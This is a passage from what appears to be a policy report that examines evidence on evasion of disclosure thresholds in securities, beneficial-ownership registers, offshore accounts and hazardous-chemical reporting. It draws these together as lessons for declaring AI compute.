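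They tested several possible motives. A short seller might fear that imitators will drive up the fee for borrowing the shares, or that the lender will ask for them back. If so, avoidance should be strongest in companies whose shares are hard to borrow or trade, but it was not. Banks might worry about their reputations, and German investors about seeming unpatriotic. Neither group avoided the threshold more than other investors did, but this test was weak because each group made up only about 2% of the observations.

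The evidence fits better with investors wanting to protect valuable information. The economists looked only at short positions that never became public, and compared those of investors who had stopped just below the threshold with those of investors who had disclosed at least one other short position. Adjusted for market risk, the shares shorted by the secretive investors fell by about 0.05% a day, while those shorted by the other group fell by less than 0.02% a day, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

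The 2016 paper suggested that funds feared losing access to company managers, which hedge-fund associations said had happened to their members. The 2021 article instead concluded that investors wanted to stop competitors from working out their strategies. It found no evidence that borrowing fees, recalled shares or short squeezes (when a rising price forces short sellers to buy) were the reason.

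### The effect on share prices

If well-informed investors stop selling at 0.49%, bad news about a company should take longer to reach its share price. To test this, Jank and colleagues followed companies in which at least one investor was in the 0.4–0.5% band and never went above it. Shares in these companies then lost about 0.05% a day after adjusting for risk, or roughly 1% a month.

The economists had to identify these positions in hindsight, which could distort the result. A short seller whose bet pays off quickly may take the profit instead of adding to the position, so positions that never grew might tend to be ones where the price fell. But this bias should appear at any size, and the economists found no significant fall when they repeated the test with imaginary thresholds above and below the real one. They also found none when the same positions were smaller. The threshold itself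 seems to have slowed the price adjustment.

### Does publication harm legitimate trading?

The Managed Funds Association, an interested party that represents hedge funds, asked the consultancy Copenhagen Economics to study the effects of public disclosure. The resulting paper, Lunde, Jensen and colleagues' *Market Impact of Short Sale Position Disclosures* (2021), argues that disclosure does harm by stopping informed investors from acting on what they know and by leading other investors to copy the published positions.

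The evidence for the first claim is fairly strong and comes largely from the German study, by researchers at a central bank and universities.

For the second claim, Lunde and colleagues used data from 2015 to 2020 covering about 73% of share trading in the EU. In the four days after one investor disclosed a short position in a company, the probability of another disclosure was about 12 percentage points higher than usual. The company's daily return fell by 0.06 percentage points and its volatility rose by 1.5%, so a share that typically moves 2% a day would move about 2.03%. The researchers interpreted the fall as a sign that imitators push prices down too far. But prices would also fall if the first short seller was right and the market was catching up. A later rebound would be better evidence of overshooting.

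It's also hard to tell whether investors are copying each other or reacting to the same news. ESMA found that 60% of the notifications in the four weeks after a confidential one arrived within the first five days, even though other investors can't see confidential notifications. On average, about 12 different investors reported a position in the same company within five days of a notification, whether that notification was confidential or public. This suggests that few new investors take short positions just because they have read a disclosure. But ESMA also found that the odds of a notification being above 0.5% were about six times as high when there had been a public disclosure in the previous week, so existing short sellers may be more willing to go above 0.5% once a rival has publicly disclosed a position.

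Danish data, which include confidential positions, give the copying claim some support. Lunde and colleagues found that changes in public positions affected the total amount disclosed later more than twice as much as changes in confidential positions did. Changes in confidential positions still had some effect, which the researchers acknowledge is a sign that they had not fully controlled for bad news.

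Short sellers can also lose their secrecy without a public register. *Securities lending and information acquisition* (Greppmair, Jank and colleagues, 2024) found that German mutual funds learn about demand from short sellers when they lend out shares, and sell their own holdings before large short positions become public. Still, the evidence that the register discourages informed trading is good enough to treat this effect as a real drawback of publishing names. A confidential report to a regulator avoids most of the problem.

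### Why the avoidance was visible

The public register contained only 21% of the German observations and gave no sign that anyone was staying below 0.5%. Calculating bunching requires a count of holders below the threshold, and the register contains none. The economists could study avoidance at 0.5% only because investors also had to report confidentially from 0.2%. The studies of US companies also had data from below the threshold, because companies below $75 million state their float in their annual reports too. A regulator that wants to know how many holders stop just below its main threshold needs some information from below it, which is one argument for a two-level threshold for compute.

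Jank and colleagues could not test whether investors also avoided crossing the lower threshold of 0.2%, because nobody reported positions smaller than that. When EU regulators temporarily lowered this threshold to 0.1% during the COVID-19 pandemic, positions between 0.1% and 0.2% made up a significant part of all short positions, according to a summary of ESMA's *Opinion for the adjustment of the threshold set out in Article 5(2)* (2021), which recommended making the change permanent.

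## Positions held through derivatives, nominees and foreign accounts

Staying just below a threshold limits the size of an investor's position, but some investors have gone far above one without appearing in the filings. In some cases the rule counted only shares they could vote or sell. In others, the title was held for them by a company, a trust or a nominee (a person or firm that holds an asset in its own name on another's behalf).

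### How a total return swap works

A total return swap is a contract that gives an investor the gains and losses on shares she doesn't own. Suppose a fund wants to bet on a company whose shares trade at $50:

1. The fund and a bank sign a one-year swap on 1 million shares, worth $50 million. The fund pays the bank a deposit, called margin, of $10 million.
2. The bank buys 1 million shares to protect itself, since it will owe the fund money if the price rises.
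3. Over the year the price rises to $60 and the company pays a dividend of $1 a share. The bank owes the fund $11 million, which it has made on its own shares.
4. The fund owes the bank interest on $50 million. At 5% that comes to $2.5 million, so the fund's profit is $8.5 million.

The fund would have made the same profit by borrowing $50 million at 5% and buying the shares. If the price had instead fallen to $40, with no dividend, the fund would have owed the bank $10 million plus the interest.

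The swap contract doesn't oblige the bank to buy the shares, but the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit explains in *CSX Corp. v. The Children's Inv. Fund Mgmt* (2011) that banks usually do. The bank then owns the shares and has the votes. If the swap is cash-settled, the two sides settle in money at the end and the fund has no right to the shares. Funds have ordinary reasons for using swaps, such as cheaper borrowing or lower tax. But the duty to file a Schedule 13D depends on the power to vote or sell shares, and on paper the fund has neither power.

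### CSX v. The Children's Investment Fund

In October 2006 a London hedge fund, The Children's Investment Fund (TCI), began buying swaps on shares of CSX, one of the largest US railroads. It wanted CSX to change its policies and, if necessary, its managers. The trial judge, Kaplan, in *CSX Corporation v. The Children's Investment Fund Management (UK) LLP*, set out how the position grew:

| Date | TCI's exposure, as a share of CSX | What CSX or TCI had filed publicly about it |
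|---|---|---|
| End of October 2006 | 1.7% | Nothing |
| End of December 2006 | 8.8% | Nothing |
| 15 February 2007 | 13.6% | Nothing |
| 18 April 2007 | 15.1% | CSX reported that TCI had a "significant economic position", without a figure |

TCI's position in CSX passed 5% between mid-November and the end of December 2006, but it was held entirely through swaps, and TCI owned no CSX shares until March 2007. A buyer of ordinary shares would have had ten days after passing 5% to file a Schedule 13D. TCI filed one about a year later, on 19 December 2007, together with another hedge fund, 3G. According to Akin Gump's *U.S. District Court Rules on Disclosure of Total Return Swaps* (2008), the two funds disclosed that they owned 8.3% of CSX and had swaps on about another 11.8%.

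CSX's managers knew much more than its shareholders did. Within weeks of its first swap, TCI told the managers that it had $300 million invested in the company, and in February it claimed to own 14%. In March TCI filed an antitrust notice that it planned to buy at least $500 million of CSX shares, which led CSX to mention TCI in its April report. The shareholders most likely to have lost out were those who sold during 2007 without knowing how large a position an activist had built.

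The main question in the case was whether TCI was the beneficial owner of the shares that its banks had bought. The SEC's staff told the court in a letter that it was not, according to *SEC Staff Advises That 13D Disclosure Requirements Do Not Extend to Total* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2008). The argument for this view is that the banks owed TCI money but had no obligation to give it the votes attached to the shares.

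Kaplan saw good arguments on the other side. Some banks refuse to vote shares they hold for a swap, but others may vote as the client would like because they want its future business. The parties can also agree at any time to end a swap by handing over the shares. In autumn 2007, TCI moved swaps on about 9% of CSX to two banks, and its head, Christopher Hohn, acknowledged discussing whether those banks would help in a shareholder vote.

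Kaplan relied on an anti-evasion rule and didn't decide whether a swap alone makes its holder a beneficial owner. The rule treats someone as a beneficial owner if they use a contract to avoid becoming one as part of a scheme to evade reporting. He found that TCI had spread its swaps among eight banks so that none of them would have to report. Under this reasoning, another fund with identical swaps might have nothing to report if it had chosen them to save tax, so the regulator would have to prove what the fund intended.

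Kaplan ordered the funds not to break the rule again, but he held that he had no power to stop them voting their shares and left any penalty to the SEC or the Justice Department. The appeals court agreed about the votes, because the funds had filed in December 2007 and shareholders had until the following June to consider the information. Its three judges could not agree about swaps, so in July 2011, nearly five years after TCI's first swap, they left that question open and asked the lower court for further findings on whether TCI and 3G had acted as a group.

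### Archegos

Bill Hwang ran Archegos Capital Management, a family office, which is a firm that manages one family's money. In April 2022 US authorities charged Hwang and three employees over its collapse, and in 2024 a jury convicted him of fraud and market manipulation. The figures below come mainly from the charges.

According to the SEC, Archegos was worth about $1.5 billion in March 2020 and had $10 billion of exposure to share prices. A year later it was worth more than $36 billion and had $160 billion of exposure. Business Insider, citing the SEC's complaint, reported that Archegos's swaps gave it exposure to 70% of the shares of GSX Techedu, an education company, and to over 60% of one class of shares in the broadcaster Discovery. The Department of Justice alleged that by 24 March 2021 Hwang effectively controlled more than half of the freely trading shares of the media company Viacom,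 and that nobody outside Archegos knew.

These positions were more than ten times the 5% threshold, but investors did not have to report buying or selling swaps, as the law firm Day Pitney explained. Family offices also did not have to give regulators the information about their holdings and debts that large hedge funds did. Other investors, and the companies themselves, could therefore mistake the rising prices for a sign of ordinary demand.

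In March 2021 several of the shares fell sharply. The banks demanded more margin, Archegos could not pay, and the banks sold the shares they held as hedges for its swaps. Governance for Stakeholders' *Archegos case study* (2023) puts Hwang's reported loss at $20 billion and the banks' reported losses at $10 billion.

The banks lost money because owning the shares protected them only against a rise in the price. If the price fell, they depended on the fund to make up the difference. In the earlier example, if the shares fell from $50 to $30, the fund would owe the bank $20 million. If it could not pay, the bank would keep the $10 million deposit and lose the other $10 million.

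Archegos had swaps with at least ten banks, and each bank had little or no view of Archegos's swaps with the others, according to Hedge Fund Law Report's *SEC, CFTC and DOJ Charge Archegos and Principals*. A bank that knew the size of the whole position could have demanded a larger deposit or refused the business. But the banks had to rely on what Archegos told them, and the CFTC alleged that Archegos had misrepresented the size of its largest positions and its total exposure.

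### The SEC's proposed rule on large swap positions

Since 8 November 2021, US rules have required firms to report swaps of this kind to data repositories, which collect trade records for regulators. CSFME, a research centre on financial markets, points out that Archegos's swaps had not been subject to that requirement. In December 2021 the SEC proposed Rule 10B-1, which would go further.

The SEC proposal would have required any person, including a family office, whose swap position exceeded a certain threshold to promptly file a report called Schedule 10B. According to AIMA, a trade body for hedge funds, the report would name the holder and list the swap position, any holding of the underlying shares and any position in related instruments. The SEC would then publish the information.

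In June 2023 the SEC's economists released the memo *Supplemental data and analysis regarding the proposed reporting thresholds* (2023), and the agency invited more comments. Jones Day's *SEC Reopens Comment Period for Proposed SBS Rule* (2023) explains that the economists used about a year of repository data to examine how often activist investors would have had to report under the proposed thresholds. They had to use outside data and Schedule 13D filings to identify which legal entities might be activists. Critics called the analysis flawed, and some wanted the thresholds to single out large one-way bets.

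The SEC never adopted Rule 10B-1. Marcus, Tropp and colleagues (2025) report in *SEC Withdraws Gensler-Era Shareholder Proposal Rule* that on 12 June 2025 the SEC withdrew 14 proposals made under the previous chair, and Proskauer's *SEC Withdraws Fourteen Rule Proposals* lists it among them. The withdrawal did not affect a companion rule against fraud in swaps, which the SEC had adopted in 2023.

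Regulators can now look for another Archegos in the repository data, provided that someone adds up each investor's swaps across banks. Shareholders of a company in CSX's position still would not know who held swaps on its stock, because the holders' names are not public. Publishing the names would inform shareholders, but it might also deter some well-informed investors, as the EU's register of short positions seems to.

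### Registers of beneficial owners

A swap gives one party the profit on an asset while another holds the title. Using a company, trust or nominee puts the title in another name, and several governments have set up registers to identify the people who own or control the asset. Since 2016 the UK has required its companies to name their "persons with significant control", meaning people who hold more than 25% of the shares or votes, or who have significant influence or control by other means.

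After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Parliament applied a similar test to foreign companies and other entities that own land in the UK. Entities that had acquired their property since 1999 had until 31 January 2023 to name their beneficial owners in the Register of Overseas Entities. A regulated UK professional must verify the information, and the entities must update it once a year. Those that don't comply face fines, criminal penalties and restrictions on selling the property.

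Advani, Poux and colleagues (2023), in *Catch me if you can*, compared this register with the Land Registry's list of property owned by foreign entities. On 1 August 2023 such entities held 152,000 properties in England and Wales. For 71% of the properties, essential information about the beneficial owners was either missing or closed to the public. The reasons overlapped:

- Between 12% and 17% of the entities had not registered, although the law required it.
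- About 10% of registered entities named no beneficial owner at all. Others named only people who controlled the entity and did not stand to profit from it.
- At least 27% were part of a trust structure, so the public could not see who benefited.
- In 34% of cases, at least one of the owners named was itself a company. Readers then had to find that company's owners elsewhere, if they could.

The 71% figure depends on what the register is for. Advani and colleagues wanted to know who benefits from each property, and counted information as missing if only officials could see it. The government argued that the register was meant to identify the owners of the foreign entity, who may not be the people who benefit from the property. It also argued that information about trusts should stay confidential. On that narrower view the register did better, but even the government lacked essential information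 for about 38% of the entities.

The entities that named no owner may have complied with the law. If five people each own 20% of a company that holds a £100 million building, and none controls the company in some other way, none reaches the 25% threshold and all can remain unnamed. But some entities may have had owners they should have named. Of those that listed no owner, 86% stated that they had identified none, and the professional who verified the rest of the information did not have to check that statement.

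Nominees and trustees who owned shares did not have to tell the registrar, Companies House, whom they were acting for, according to the University of Warwick's *Catch me if you can*. Poux told the LSE that some rules had been broken but that flawed legislation had caused most of the problems.

Advani and colleagues recommended lowering the threshold to 5% and making owners state the size of their stakes. Stating the sizes would be useful at any threshold, because if an entity named one owner with 30% and another with 28%, anyone could see that 42% was unaccounted for. They also recommended targeted and random checks, like those tax authorities use, because nobody can inspect every filing by hand.

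To estimate how many entities had failed to register, the researchers compared the Land Registry's list of foreign owners with the register. The two lists shared no reference number, so they matched company names, allowing for different spellings. About 5,500 owners on the Land Registry's list had no match. The researchers searched by hand for a random sample of 100 of these and found 13 on the register under slightly different names. After allowing for such errors, for properties already sold and for purchases before 1999, they estimated that between 3,400 and 4,900 entities had failed to register. They could not have made this estimate from the register alone, because it does not include entities that never registered.

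Newer evidence is more limited. In a Commons debate in November 2025, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Financial Transparency* (2025), a speaker cited a finding by the campaign group Transparency International UK that the register did not flag about £700 million of UK property linked to sanctioned Russians in 2022. The deadline for registering was January 2023, so some of the entities holding that property may still have had time to comply.

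### Foreign bank accounts

US taxpayers must file a Report of Foreign Bank and Financial Accounts (FBAR) if their foreign accounts together exceed $10,000 at any time in the year. The rule also covers money they hold indirectly, for example through a foreign shell company. But until the late 2000s a person who ignored it was unlikely to be caught, because banking secrecy in tax havens kept US investigators from seeing the accounts.

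In 2008 a former employee of the Swiss bank UBS revealed that the bank was helping Americans evade tax. The US government demanded the names of 52,000 customers, and under a settlement UBS handed over 4,450. In the next two years six countries, including Switzerland, signed agreements to share information about suspected evaders. In March 2009 the US tax authority, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), offered reduced penalties and no prosecution to people who came forward. They still had to pay their back taxes and a fifth of the value of the accounts they disclosed.

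*Taxing Hidden Wealth* (Johannesen, Langetieg and colleagues, 2020) found that this campaign led about 50,000 people to disclose accounts worth about $100 billion, an average of $2 million per person. Their reported investment income rose by between $2 billion and $4 billion a year, which brought in between $0.6 billion and $1.2 billion in tax.

*Taxing Hidden Wealth* (2019), the working-paper version by Johannesen, Langetieg and colleagues, sets out the comparison behind the estimate. In each year from 2005 to 2008, about 40,000 US residents disclosed foreign accounts for the first time. In 2009 about 90,000 did, and the total value of the accounts disclosed rose from less than $30 billion a year to $135 billion. Only about 15,000 people used the IRS programme. Most of the others began to file without admitting that they should have done so before.

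Some of them may have been paying their taxes all along and only just have heard of the form. But the researchers have good evidence that many had been hiding money:

- Among people with US addresses, the number of first-time filers with accounts in tax havens tripled, while the number without such accounts rose by 65%.
- First-time filers with accounts in the Cayman Islands went from about 300 to about 4,500.
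- There was little change among Americans living abroad, who have an everyday reason to hold a foreign account.
- New filers also began to report more investment income, and reports from US banks did not account for the increase.

The study can't separate the effects of the UBS case, the new agreements and the reduced penalties, because all three came at about the same time. The $100 billion was also only about a tenth of the roughly $1 trillion that US households were thought to hold offshore. Johannesen and colleagues cite other research in which account holders responded to enforcement by moving money to less cooperative havens or putting it in the names of anonymous companies. There is also a theory that enforcement mostly brings people with smaller accounts into compliance.

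### What reports from banks changed

All of these people came forward before foreign banks began to report their accounts directly. In 2010 Congress passed the Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act (FATCA), which pressed foreign banks to report all accounts held by US taxpayers. The first reports were due in 2015. The prospect of such a law may have encouraged some of the disclosures in 2009, since members of Congress proposed it that October.

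Under the earlier agreements, the IRS could ask a tax haven only about a specific taxpayer, and only if it already had evidence of evasion, so it had no way to find accounts it didn't know about. Under FATCA, the IRS receives account information whether or not it suspects anyone.

Johannesen, Reck and colleagues used these reports to estimate in *The Offshore World According to FATCA* (2024) that US taxpayers hold about $4 trillion in foreign accounts, almost half of it in tax havens. This figure is for a later period than the earlier $1 trillion and includes accounts that their owners had properly declared, so the difference between the two does not measure how much people had been hiding. But the new figure comes from account records, whereas earlier researchers had to infer offshore wealth from indirect evidence.

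Combining reports from different banks can show one customer's whole position, but it helps less when the customer is a company or partnership acting for others, because someone still has to find the people behind it. Johannesen, Reck and colleagues did this for partnerships by combining the banks' reports with other tax records. They found that more than 60% of people in the top 0.01% by income held foreign accounts, directly or through a partnership.

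## Late, inaccurate and missing securities filings

Some investors file late, file wrong figures or don't file at all, even when a rule plainly requires them to report a holding. Most research on these failures concerns Form 13F, the quarterly list of large managers' holdings. Both the filings and their corrections are public, so researchers can compare what a manager first reported with what it reported later.

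### Who checked Form 13F

The SEC Office of Inspector General's *Review of the SEC's Section 13(f) Reporting Requirements* (Report 480, September 2010) found that no SEC division or office was assigned to review Form 13F filings or considered it part of its work. The Center for Public Integrity, an investigative news organisation, reported that many filings contained errors, which went undetected unless a reader spotted one in EDGAR and called the SEC.

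SEC staff did examine requests for confidential treatment, in which a manager asks to keep certain positions off the public list for a time. *Do Hedge Funds Strategically Misreport Their Holdings?* (Cao, Da and colleagues, 2025) quotes the inspector general's finding that staff mostly checked other filings only after a member of the public or another SEC office had raised a problem. Readers can notice when a filing values a $50 share at $5,000, but they have no way to notice a holding that the manager left out.

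The inspector general called the reporting requirements outdated and suggested that the SEC consider raising the $100 million threshold, as it unsuccessfully proposed in 2020. Since 2013 managers have had to file the form as structured data, which makes it easier to search for errors by computer. They can also explain a correction in one of the form's fields. But Cao and colleagues describe the SEC's oversight of the form as limited.

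### Wrong prices in banks' filings

The value of a holding on a Form 13F divided by the number of shares should equal the stock's closing price on the last trading day of the quarter, which is the same for every manager who holds it. Suppose a bank reports 1 million shares worth $25 million, but the shares closed at $50. Either the value should be $50 million or the bank held only 500,000 shares, and the filing alone doesn't show which.

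Anderson and Brockman made this comparison in *Form 13f (Mis) Filings* for a group of prominent bank holding companies (companies that own banks). Most of the prices were wrong. On average, the lowest price any bank reported for a share was about 50% too low, and the highest was about 13% too high. If the prices were correct and the share counts wrong, the errors were large enough to distort calculations of who owned what percentage of a company.

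Amended filings did not fix the problem, and some were less accurate than the originals. The banks also reported securities that did not belong in the filings because they were not on the SEC's official list. The researchers found significant differences between the filings and the ownership figures that 30 of the largest US companies gave in their annual proxy statements. Some of these differences may not be errors, because the two documents can refer to different dates and use different tests of ownership.

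These findings are evidence of poor data rather than concealment. A bank gains little by misstating a closing price that anyone can look up, and listing too many securities would do little to hide its holdings. The public price also made the errors easy to find. Outsiders have no similar published figure for checking how many AI chips a company declares.

Hedge funds have more reason to misstate values, because investors judge them on their returns. Cici, Kempf and Puetz (2010) concluded from 13F valuations that hedge fund advisers intentionally misvalue shares to smooth their reported returns. The conclusion held when they excluded shares that were hard to price. The misvaluation was worse among advisers that reported their results to commercial databases, where prospective clients compare funds, and it increased after they began reporting. If the conclusion is right, this is deliberate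 misreporting, but it affects the value of a holding and not the number of shares, so it would not hide a stake from the company that issued them.

### Hedge funds that correct their filings

A manager that finds an error in its Form 13F must promptly file an amendment. One type of amendment, a restatement, corrects the original list of holdings. Cao and colleagues collected the filings of 1,550 hedge fund companies from March 1999 to June 2018. They extracted the holdings with a program and then checked them by hand. The sample has 60,007 original filings and 2,043 restatements. About 40% of the companies restated at least once.

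The average restatement changed 72 holdings, but half of the restatements changed 11 or fewer. About 64% of the changed holdings had been missing from the original filing or were listed with too few shares. The other 36% were listed with too many shares or should not have been listed. Under-reporting was therefore more common than over-reporting, but by less than one would expect if every error were an attempt to hide something.

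The researchers first removed the restatements that looked like honest corrections. They excluded 337 filed within five days of the original, then read the remaining 1,706 and excluded another 264 with obvious technical causes. In some, the manager had swapped the columns for share numbers and market values, and in others it had cut digits off the share counts. That left 1,442 restatements whose motives were unclear.

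They examined share prices for signs of intent. Suppose a fund learns something good about a company in March and starts buying its shares. It owns 100,000 on 31 March but is still buying when its filing is due on 15 May, so it declares only 40,000. On 1 June the good news becomes public and the price jumps. On 10 June the fund files a restatement showing 100,000 shares. If a clerk had typed the wrong number, there would be no particular reason for the price to rise between the two filings. A pattern of unusual returns in that period would therefore suggest that funds had been hiding valuable information.

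The researchers compared the restated holdings with holdings in the same funds' filings that needed no correction. They adjusted the returns for risk in two ways. The first uses a statistical model with four factors, such as the movement of the whole market. The second subtracts the return on a portfolio of shares with similar company size, valuation and past performance. The table shows how much more the restated holdings earned per day than the comparison holdings between the original filing and the restatement, in basis points (hundredths of a percentage point).

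| When the fund restated | Restatements | Extra daily return, four-factor model | Extra daily return, similar shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same quarter as the original filing | 582 | 31.6 | 1.9 |
| Next quarter | 299 | 4.8 | 1.2 |
| One of the two quarters after that | 216 | −0.3 (not significant) | −1.6 |
| Later | 345 | 0.2 (not significant) | 0.6 (not significant) |
| All | 1,442 | 13.8 | 0.9 |

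Private information loses its value quickly, so a fund that was hiding something should correct its filing soon afterwards. The timing of the extra returns fits this theory, since they appear only in the first two rows. The direction of the returns mostly fits too. Under the four-factor model, shares that funds had left out or understated did better than the comparison holdings, and shares they had overstated did worse.

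But the size of the effect depends heavily on the method. Across all restatements, the four-factor estimate is about 15 times the other estimate, which is only weakly significant. The four-factor model also gives an implausible result for the comparison holdings, which needed no correction. In filings that funds corrected within the same quarter, these holdings beat the model by 10.6 basis points a day, or about 27% a year. The model may be unreliable over periods of a few weeks. The smaller estimate is probably the better guide, and it is still evidence of some deliberate misreporting.

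### Could the errors have been honest?

The researchers considered several other explanations for these patterns:

- Funds might add random errors to their filings to confuse imitators. Random errors, however, would not be related to later returns.
- Inexperienced staff might make more mistakes. But younger hedge fund companies were no more likely to restate than older ones.
- Some funds gave an innocent reason for restating, such as having uploaded the wrong file. Excluding the 90 restatements that came with an explanation made little difference.
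- A fund might notice an honest mistake because the share price had jumped. In an earlier draft, Cao, Da and colleagues (2024), in *Hedge Funds' Misreporting*, found that the result survived when they excluded holdings with extreme returns.
- Restated holdings might do well whoever owns them. The earlier draft tested this with mutual funds and pension funds, which have less reason to hide their trades, and found no unusual returns.

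The comparison with mutual and pension funds is the most persuasive of these, because their staff presumably make clerical errors too.

The two drafts have different results, however, for holdings whose size the fund later revised. In the 2024 draft, which used a different sample and stricter filters, shares had unusual returns when the fund had revised its holding downwards, but not when it had revised it upwards. In the 2025 draft, upward revisions have the stronger effect, and the effect of downward revisions disappears when the researchers compare those shares with similar ones. Only the result for holdings missing from the original filing is much the same in both drafts. The evidence that hedge funds sometimes omit positions on purpose is therefore stronger than the evidence that they deliberately misstate the size of positions they list.

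It is also hard to interpret why funds with larger portfolios and more trading were more likely to restate. The 2025 draft attributes this to their having more private information and more reason to hide it, but their staff also have more chances to make mistakes. In the 2024 draft, the researchers themselves treated long lists of corrections from companies with many funds as probably honest.

A fund may correct a false filing that nobody was likely to check because it wants other investors to copy its purchases once it has finished buying. The average restated holding rose by about 0.4% more than expected in the three days around the restatement. The *Internet Appendix to "Do Hedge Funds Strategically Misreport Their Holdings?"* reports a similar rise after excluding companies that had announced news in the previous week. Investors evidently learned something from the corrections, but they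 would also have done so if the original error had been innocent.

Even if all 1,442 unexplained restatements corrected deliberate errors, they would amount to about 2.4% of the original filings. The true share of false filings could be higher, since a fund that lies and never corrects itself does not appear in the data. For this reason, Cao and colleagues believe they have underestimated the problem. Measuring the true share would require an independent record of what the funds held, such as their brokers' accounts.

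Some evidence suggests that scrutiny affects how funds report. Funds restated less often if the SEC had refused more of their confidentiality requests or if people had downloaded more of their earlier filings. This is only a correlation, and a fund that restates less may be reporting more accurately or merely correcting fewer of its errors.

Corrections also do not always reach the people who use the data. The 2024 draft by Cao and colleagues found that 47% of restated holdings were not accurately recorded in the Thomson Reuters database, which many academics use instead of the original filings. The effect on total holdings was small, but an error in one fund's report could remain in the database long after the fund had corrected it.

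### Lawful delay

A manager can use the 45-day filing period to keep its holdings private for weeks without misreporting anything. Christoffersen, Danesh and Musto (2018), in *Why Do Institutions Delay Reporting Their Shareholdings?*, examined filings from 1999 to 2012 and found that the average manager took 37 days to file. About 5% filed within two weeks, which shows that early filing is possible, while 30% waited 45 days or longer. Some of those who took longer than 45 days were still on time, because a deadline that falls on a weekend or holiday moves to the next business day. About 2% of the filings arrived after 49 days, which was late even with that extension.

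The researchers tested three possible reasons for waiting to file. The first was to stop others from copying a manager's investment ideas, and they found no evidence for it. The second was to prevent front-running, in which traders predict a manager's next trades and trade first. Managers did wait longer after clients put in or took out a lot of money, which forces a manager to trade. The effect was stronger for withdrawals, when the manager has to sell existing holdings and its trades are easier to predict. The effect appeared only among index funds and other less active investors.

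The third reason for delay was to hide voting power. Suppose a company sets 20 March as the record date for a merger vote, so anyone who owns shares that day can vote at the meeting on 5 May. A hedge fund buys 3% of the company on 10 March. Its stake is below the 5% threshold for a Schedule 13D, and its Form 13F is not due until 15 May, ten days after the vote. Christoffersen and colleagues found that hedge funds and other active managers filed later when they had increased their holdings in a quarter with such a record date. This looks like deliberate concealment, but it is legal if they file within 45 days of the end of the quarter.

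Listed companies have objected to the delay. In February 2013 the stock exchange operator NYSE Euronext and two associations representing companies asked the SEC to cut the filing deadline from 45 days to two. Investment managers replied that faster disclosure would expose them to front-runners and leave them less time to check their figures. The SEC has kept the 45-day deadline.

Managers can also ask the SEC for confidential treatment of particular holdings. They must describe the investment programme they want to protect and state when they will disclose the positions. If the SEC refuses, or when its permission expires, they have six business days to add the holdings to the public record. About 5% of the companies in the restatement study had filed such additions, but 22 had each filed more than 20. Around 95% of these filings came more than a quarter after the date of the holdings.

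The positions that managers ask the SEC to keep confidential tend to be valuable. According to Christoffersen and colleagues, Aragon, Hertzel and Shi found in *Why Do Hedge Funds Avoid Disclosure?* (2013) that these positions earned significant abnormal returns. When a manager makes such a request, the SEC at least knows that the position exists and can refuse to keep it confidential. A manager that omits the position and corrects the filing later avoids that review, so managers have a reason to skip the request if the regulator checks requests but not ordinary reports.

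### Penalties for late and missing reports

For many years the SEC rarely punished anyone for breaking Form 13F rules. In the best-known case, it censured Quattro Global Capital and fined it $100,000 for filing no 13F reports between 2002 and 2005. Cao and colleagues could find no case of a fund being penalized for a false figure that it later restated.

The SEC became more active in September 2024, when it charged 11 managers with failing to file Form 13F. Nine of them agreed to pay a total of more than $3.4 million. The other two paid nothing, because they had reported their own failures and cooperated.

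It has also brought two groups of cases over late reports on individual companies' shares. These involved Schedules 13D and 13G and the separate reports that directors, officers and holders of more than 10% must file when they trade:

| | September 2023 | September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 6 insiders and large shareholders, 5 companies | 23 companies and individuals |
| Range of fines | $66,000 to $200,000 | $10,000 to $200,000 for individuals, $40,000 to $750,000 for companies |
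| Total fines | Over $1.5 million | Over $3.8 million |

Some of the companies had agreed to file on behalf of their directors and officers but failed to do so on time. The respondents settled without admitting or denying the findings, and the SEC did not have to prove that anyone meant to file late. The cases therefore show lateness but provide little evidence of motive. They also can't be used to estimate what share of all reports is late, because the SEC chose whom to charge.

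SEC staff found the late filers by analysing data. A late Schedule 13D is fairly easy to detect this way because it gives the date of the event that made it due, which a computer can compare with the filing date. The same method won't find a shareholder who never files, so the SEC needs another source for those cases, such as a broker's records or a tip.

In January 2025 the SEC sued Elon Musk over his purchases of Twitter shares in 2022. It alleged that his stake had passed 5% by 14 March and that he should have disclosed it by 24 March, under the ten-day deadline then in force, but did not do so until 4 April. According to the complaint, he bought more than $500 million of shares after the deadline, and the delay saved him at least $150 million. By comparison, the largest fine in the September 2024 group was $750,000.

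## Declared and actual stocks of hazardous materials

AI chips are physical objects, like chemicals and nuclear material, so declarations of those materials hold some lessons for compute that securities filings do not. A broker has a record of a shareholder's shares even if she never files, while a pile of fertilizer in a shed may appear only in its owner's records. But an inspector can visit the shed, weigh the pile and take samples.

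### A fertilizer depot that never filed

On 17 April 2013, about 30 tons of ammonium nitrate exploded during a fire at a fertilizer depot in the town of West, Texas. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *West Fertilizer Company Fire and Explosion* (2016) lists 15 deaths, 12 of them emergency responders, and more than 260 injuries.

Terrorists have made bombs from ammonium nitrate, including the one that killed 168 people in Oklahoma City in 1995. The Department of Homeland Security therefore issued rules in 2007 that required many facilities to report stocks above a threshold. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed these rules after the 2013 explosion in West, Texas. GAO's *Chemical Safety* (2014) gives the threshold as 2,000 pounds for the type commonly used as fertilizer and 400 pounds for a type more often used as an explosive.

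West had not contacted DHS, although in 2012 it had told the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the state of Texas that it had 270 tons of ammonium nitrate, as the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of Fertilizers* recounts. That is 540,000 pounds. Northern Ag Network's *West Blast Preventable, Others at Risk* adds that the company gave the same figure to the county's emergency planners. Two separate laws required these reports, and they sent the information to different places:

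| | Security report | Emergency-planning report |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold for this fertilizer | 2,000 pounds in transport packaging | 10,000 pounds |
| Who did not have to file | Farms and some other agricultural sites | Farms; retailers selling fertilizer to the final customer |
| Who received it | DHS | State and local authorities |
| Did West file? | No | Yes |

It seems more likely that the company did not know about the DHS rule, or neglected it, than that it meant to hide its stock, because a company hiding its stock would probably not have told the state and the county about it. Processing Magazine's *Texas fertilizer plant failed to report ammonium nitrate amounts* reports that a congressman took the opposite view and called the company "willfully off the grid".

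It is also unclear how far West was above the threshold. Press reports used the 400-pound figure, which applied to the other type of ammonium nitrate. DHS counted fertilizer only if it was in transport packaging, such as bulk bags or tank cars, but West kept fertilizer loose in wooden bins, so the amount that counted may have been much less than 270 tons.

### Other facilities missing from the federal list

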